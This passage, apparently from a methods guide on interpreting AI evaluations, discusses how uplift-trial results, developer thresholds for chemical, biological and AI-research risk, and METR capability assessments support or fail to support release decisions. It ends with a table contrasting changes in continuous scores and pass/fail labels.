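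The primary result supports the claim that few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI, and that the trial detected no increase with AI. It does not justify the claim that AI gives no help. The progress results justify a larger or longer trial of whether AI helps people get further, but not the claim that more people would succeed. Both sets of results concern models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced models.

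### May this model be released?

A release decision combines an estimate of risk with a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, so it needs a cut-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, shows how a developer can turn many graded results into a yes-or-no decision. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk: CB-1, for help with existing weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had applied to earlier models.

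In the card's summary, the CB-2 finding rests on specific weaknesses rather than on an average score below a pass mark. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 across the whole set of tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in the earlier model. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. This works like a list of mandatory criteria, where strength in one area cannot make up for failure in another. Overall scores could therefore rise considerably without changing the finding, while a small improvement on the disqualifying weaknesses could change it.

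In the wording about CB-1, "we treat" describes a decision about precautions, which a developer can reasonably take before it has proof. Applying safeguards to a 2026 model is consistent with finding no significant effect in a trial of 2025 models. The models differ, and applying safeguards requires less proof than claiming an effect, because unnecessary safeguards do far less harm than a missed danger.

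For the automation of AI research, the card reports that internal measures "do not show" a sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI. An estimated speed-up of 1.5 times, with an interval from 1.1 to 2.1, would not show a doubling, but it would not rule one out either. A claim that the model is below the threshold needs an upper limit below 2, just as a claim of equivalence needs an interval inside the margin. Anthropic also relies on a judgment that the model remains far from replacing its researchers.

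Tests often cannot supply such an upper limit. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated, and METR said the tasks could not put an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on such background evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests itself.

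METR (2026) described the next version, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "a substantial step above" Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A reader who saw only the conclusions about automation would miss how quickly the models were improving. Thresholds can also change, so two findings of "below the threshold" are comparable only if the threshold stayed the same. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons.

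Before a score can decide a release automatically, someone has to check that its cut-off separates acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Kolli and colleagues advise first comparing automated verdicts with experts' verdicts. They also check that each run was valid, so that a broken test environment does not count as a failure by the model.

### If the score moved, or the labels did

An evaluator with both pass/fail labels and continuous scores for the same items will find one of four combinations. In the table below, the score has moved if its mean changed by more than it does when the unchanged model is rerun, and the labels have moved if more of them flipped than in such a rerun.

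| Score | Labels | What the evaluator may claim | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved | Did not move | The model's average score changed, but its results at this cut-off did not. Someone who acts only on these labels would have seen no difference on this test. | Did items move towards the cut-off or away from it? Do any users apply another cut-off? Did the judge or the scale change? |
| Did not move | Moved | Individual results changed. The pass rate changed too if the flips went mostly one way, and a conclusion about passes should then rest on it. | Use McNemar's test on the direction of the flips. Look for large gains on some items that hide losses on others, and check whether the grading rule changed. |
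| Moved | Moved | The model changed, and so did some pass/fail results. If the mean and the pass rate both rose clearly, it improved on this test by both measures. If they moved in opposite directions, "better" needs a stated estimand. | Compare pass rates at other reasonable cut-offs. Read the items that flipped, especially any where a failure could cause harm. |
| Did not move | Did not move | The test detected no change in either measure. A claim of equivalence also requires the confidence interval to lie within a margin declared in advance. | Did the test have enough items for that margin? Did individual scores rise and fall by equal amounts? Were most items too easy or too hard to show a change? |
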